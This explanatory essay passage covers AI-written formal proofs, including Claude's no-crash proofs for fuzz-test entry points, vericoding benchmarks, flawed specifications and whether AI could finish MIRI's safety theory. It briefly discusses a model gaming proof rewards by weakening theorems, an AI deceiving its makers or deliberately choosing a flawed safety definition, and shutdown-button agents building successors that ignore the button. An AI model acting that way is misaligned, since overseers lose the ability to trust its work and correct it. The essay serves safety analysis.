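All 123 belong to OSS-Fuzz, a Google project that tests software by fuzzing. A fuzzer feeds a program enormous numbers of random or slightly altered inputs and watches for crashes. Each test has an entry point, a short piece of code that passes the input to some part of the library. Anthropic and Theorem turned these tests into theorems. For 239 entry points, Claude proved that

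for every input smaller than 64 MB, the program exits normally,

without a crash, a failed assertion or a memory-safety error. An assertion is a condition that programmers have written into the code because they believe it always holds. A memory-safety error is an attempt to use memory in a way the program should not, and attackers often exploit such errors to take control of a computer. There are more than 2 to the power of 500 million possible inputs below 64 MB, so no fuzzer could try more than a negligible share of them.

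Claude wrote its proofs for Rocq, another proof assistant. Rocq's kernel, the small program at its core, checked them. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026) reports that the work took a few weeks. OpenNET's *Аnthropic развивает технику для формальной верификации существующего ПО при помощи AI* (2026), a Russian news report, puts the total at about 180 million lines of proof. A program of 18,000 processor instructions needed about 600,000 lines, or 33 per instruction, and no team of people would write proofs that long.

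The theorems are about compiled code, the instructions that a processor carries out, so they hold even if the compiler makes a mistake when translating the source code that programmers write. Nobody had to rewrite the libraries in a special language.

A proof attempt fails if the program has a bug that violates the theorem, so the work also exposed bugs. According to OpenNET, Claude found and fixed hundreds that fuzzing had missed. One in libexpat, a widely used library for reading XML files, let certain inputs overflow the memory set aside for them. Some of the proofs therefore apply only to the repaired versions.

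Claude also proved two things that go beyond the absence of crashes. It showed that the Linux kernel's code for the zlib compression format follows the published standard. It also wrote an interpreter for part of Python and proved that the interpreter matches a formal description of how Python behaves. To test the description, the team ran more than 1.7 million random programs on both the new interpreter and the standard one. The results agreed in 99.95% of cases, and the roughly 850 differences were known borderline cases.

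The guarantees assume a simplified model of Linux, a fixed amount of memory and a RISC-V processor, whereas most laptops and servers use other processors. The theorem does not cover the same library compiled for another processor, because the instructions are different, although the bug fixes still help. The model also leaves out programs that do several things at once, libraries loaded while a program is running, and faulty hardware. A library may also have bugs that none of the chosen entry points can reach. Anthropic could not prove the theorem for every target it tried, and is publishing the specifications of those where it failed.

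Others are working on the more common x86 processors. *Announcing Zellic's and V12's Work on x86 Binary Formal Verification* (Leip, 2026) presents what two security companies believe to be the first published machine-checked proof about a complete run of an ordinary Linux program on an x86 processor. The companies produced the proof using leading AI models, with guidance from human experts.

These proofs all establish less than the seL4 proof, which covers everything the kernel's specification requires. The no-crash theorem could hold for a compression library that silently returned the wrong data. But the saving in labour is very large.

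### Vericoding

The software in these projects mostly existed already. The physicist Max Tegmark uses "vericoding" for a harder task, in which a person supplies only a formal specification and an AI writes both the program and its proof. In a November 2025 talk, he reported that language models succeeded on 82% of such tasks in Dafny, 44% in Rust and 27% in Lean. Dafny finds much of a proof automatically, while Lean leaves more of the proof to the author.

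He also reported that success at the easier task of proving existing Dafny programs correct had risen from 68% to 96% in a year. The 96% includes every task that at least one of the tested models solved. *A benchmark for vericoding* (2025) reports that the best single model solved 89%. On a separate set of 4,006 Lean tasks, the best model solved 38% and all the models together solved 42%.

Specialised systems did better. *Aristotle* (Harmonic Team, 2025) describes an AI that combines ordinary mathematical reasoning with a search for Lean proofs. The AI reached gold-medal standard on the problems of the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad. Harmonic then tried it on VERINA, a set of 189 short programs with specifications. The company's *Aristotle Learns to Code* reports that the system proved 160 of the programs correct and proved that 23 did not meet their specifications, leaving six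 unresolved. Harmonic has since extended the system to hardware designs and C programs.

These scores are about a year old and probably understate what current models can do. But the tasks are small and self-contained, and they come with a specification. *Automating Formal Verification with Reinforcement Learning and Recursive Inference* (2026) therefore adds a second benchmark, in which a model must complete or repair proofs inside an existing codebase.

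### A correct proof of the wrong thing

Suppose someone asks an AI for a routine that sorts a list of numbers and specifies only that the result must be in ascending order. A routine that always returns an empty list meets this specification, because an empty list has no two numbers in the wrong order. The proof takes one line and any checker will accept it. The obvious repairs have gaps of their own:

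| What the specification requires of the result | A routine that meets it | Its result for [3, 1, 1] |
|---|---|---|
| Ascending order | Always return an empty list | [ ] |
| Ascending order and the same length as the input | Return the right number of zeros | [0, 0, 0] |
| Ascending order, the same length, and no number gained or lost entirely | Repeat the wrong number | [1, 3, 3] |
| Ascending order, with each number appearing exactly as often as in the input | Sort the list | [1, 1, 3] |

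The last version is correct but doesn't limit running time, so a routine could meet it by trying every possible arrangement until it finds an ordered one. A list of 20 numbers has about 2.4 × 10¹⁸ arrangements, and at a billion per second the routine could run for 77 years.

Programmers know these traps from long experience with sorting lists, but the mistakes are harder to see in less familiar subjects. In one of Harmonic's 23 failures, the program had to list the most frequent numbers in a list. The specification included a rule for ties that did not express what its author intended. Aristotle found the mismatch with the list [4, 1, 2, 1, 4], in which 4 and 1 both occur twice.

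An AI that writes the specification can introduce such errors itself. *The proof is in the spec* (Tolmach and Klaus, 2026) cites an example from a test of systems that translate informal mathematics into Lean. The researchers gave one system the false statement that if 3ˣ = 5, then 3ˣ⁺² = 51. The right answer is 9 × 5, or 45. The system's translation made *x* a natural number, but no natural number satisfies 3ˣ = 5. In logic, anything follows from an impossible assumption, so the false statement now had a valid proof.

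### Who checks the specification?

Tolmach and Klaus work for a company that sells verification, so they have a commercial interest in the answer, but the studies they cite support their concern. In one, Lean accepted 89.5% of an AI agent's translations of graduate-level mathematics, but only 60.5% of the translations were faithful to the original. In another, leading models wrote formal specifications of existing software. Nearly all the specifications had correct syntax, but they scored only about 46% for agreement with the real code. When asked to specify one program, Claude essentially reproduced the specification from the well-known research paper the program was based on.

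Using another AI as a reviewer helps only partly. AI judges missed a quarter of the faulty specifications that models wrote for Rust programs. Training may also make the problem worse, because a model rewarded for completing proofs can earn the reward by weakening the statement it has to prove.

People therefore still need to read specifications. Succinct's *An Experiment in Formal Verification with Claude* found that most of the human labour in verifying a cryptographic protocol went into the statements and definitions, which needed dozens of rounds of review. Verifying a complete protocol can require someone to read a thousand lines of Lean. Reading the Lean was still much easier than checking every argument in the original paper by hand, and Claude simplified it further by building a document that set the formal statements beside their English meanings.

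Engineers can also test a specification by running it and the real program on the same inputs and comparing the results, as Anthropic did with Python, or by checking whether it rejects wrong answers. These tests have the usual limits, but a specification is often much shorter than the program and does not behave differently when someone is watching.

The 123 libraries largely avoided this problem, because "does not crash" means nearly the same thing for every program and the fuzz tests already existed. Many serious flaws don't cause crashes. Anthropic's *Finding logic bugs without general-purpose bug oracles* (2026) deals with software that breaks unwritten rules about how it should work, for example by showing one customer another's records. Such a program may run smoothly, so automatic tools rarely detect the flaw. To prove that a program has no such flaws, someone first has to write the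 rules down.

Keles compares software to a car. The engine is like a database, whose precise job engineers can describe mathematically. The seat is like the part of a program that users see, and there are guidelines for a good seat but no formula. He wants people to stop calling whole systems "formally verified" and instead name the properties proved and the assumptions behind the proofs.

An AI's aims are harder to express as a formula than a car seat is. Verified software carries out instructions correctly, whoever gives them and for whatever purpose. Claude's Python interpreter would run a program that deletes its owner's files, and an AI could commit fraud through a bug-free email program. Verified software can stop an AI with bad aims from breaking into other computers, but it does not improve those aims.

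### Taking the knowledge out of the network

Tegmark and Omohundro's 2023 proposal to convert what a network has learned into ordinary code with a proof would also avoid the problem of aims. People would run only the code and would not deploy the most powerful networks. Tegmark gives the example that if Yoshua Bengio worked out a new way to fly a rocket to the space station, people would ask him to write the program and then verify it, rather than ask him to steer.

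One of two ways to turn a network's knowledge into code is to examine the trained network and translate its workings. In 2024 Eric Michaud, Tegmark and colleagues built a program that does this automatically for very small networks, and it recovered working Python code for 32 of 62 simple tasks, such as adding binary numbers.

The other route, called vericoding, is to ask the network to write the program. The code may work very differently from how the network performs the task internally, but this doesn't matter for safety as long as the code meets its specification.

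This method works for tasks that people can specify. Tegmark's group is helping to verify the messaging app Signal, and Keles mentions work on it by Google DeepMind. Docking a spacecraft is a good candidate too, since position, speed and fuel are numbers. It is much less clear how the method would apply to comforting a patient or judging whether an essay is misleading. People do such things well without being able to write down how, and a checker would have no specification for judging whether a program had succeeded.

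Tegmark expects this gap to shrink. He observes that cats cannot code and that people can turn a modest part of what they know into programs, and he conjectures that more intelligent networks can turn a larger share of their knowledge into code. This may be true, but it concerns only the AI's ability to write the code, and someone must still supply the specification. The companies that build AI would also have to stop selling direct access to their best models, which is most of their business.

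### Could AI finish the missing theory?

Soares and Fallenstein argued in 2014 that people should not leave certain questions to a future AI, because a machine with reasons to deceive its makers cannot be trusted to design the safeguard against deception. Checked proofs weaken this argument considerably, because if people can state exactly what they need, they can accept a solution from a machine they do not trust.

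AI also appears able to do the mathematics. Levent Alpöge, who works at Anthropic, and Claude proved the Riemann hypothesis in about six weeks. That August, Anthropic had written that it did not expect the techniques behind Claude's earlier, partial result to lead to a proof. It would be unwise to assume that any well-posed problem in MIRI's agenda is out of reach. A theory that might have taken people decades could now arrive much sooner, which is a serious answer to the complaint that it would come too late.

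But the Riemann hypothesis was well posed. Before Claude started, Lean's shared library of mathematics already contained a definition of it that mathematicians had reviewed. Novaknown considers this the most reassuring fact about the proof, since the easiest way to mislead people with a checker is to give it a theorem slightly different from the advertised one. Of 290 machine-checked files that OpenAI released with its mathematical papers in 2026, about 38 did not state the theorem that the paper claimed.

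Several of the theories MIRI wanted have no reviewed definition, and finding one is most of the problem. Suppose that in 2014 someone had asked an AI to design an agent that shuts down when people press a button and never spends resources to make a press more or less likely. Stuart Armstrong's utility indifference meets both conditions, so the AI could have returned it with a correct proof. The agent would still have built successors that ignore the button. Soares and colleagues discovered this flaw by thinking about what they had wanted from the button, and a proof checker could not have detected it.

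The unsolved questions differ in how precisely people can say what a solution must do. People can already say much of this for a faster version of logical induction, and for a formal system that lets an agent approve its successors without the known drawbacks, so an AI could look for either. No one can say as precisely what it means to find "diamond" in a machine's model of the world, let alone human welfare.

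AI can also propose definitions, prove what follows from them and search for cases in which they fail, as Aristotle did with faulty specifications. People could then reject a definition as soon as they saw a consequence they disliked. Logical induction became credible largely because so many desirable properties were shown to follow from a single condition. With AI, researchers could test hundreds of candidate definitions in the same way.

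People would still have to decide which consequences to ask about. A definition may pass every check and still fail in a case that nobody considered, and an AI could deliberately choose such a definition. Separately built AIs could look for flaws in each other's proposals, which helps if they do not share blind spots or aims. The 2014 argument therefore still holds in a narrower form, because people can delegate proving a theorem about safety but cannot yet delegate judging whether it is the right theorem.

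A proof that nobody understands would also lack part of what MIRI was looking for. Its researchers wanted to know why a system works so that they could tell when it would stop working. If a storm breaks one of the assumptions behind a water tank's controller, an engineer who understands the proof can see which step fails and what to do about it, but one who hasn't read its 17 million lines knows only that the guarantee no longer applies.
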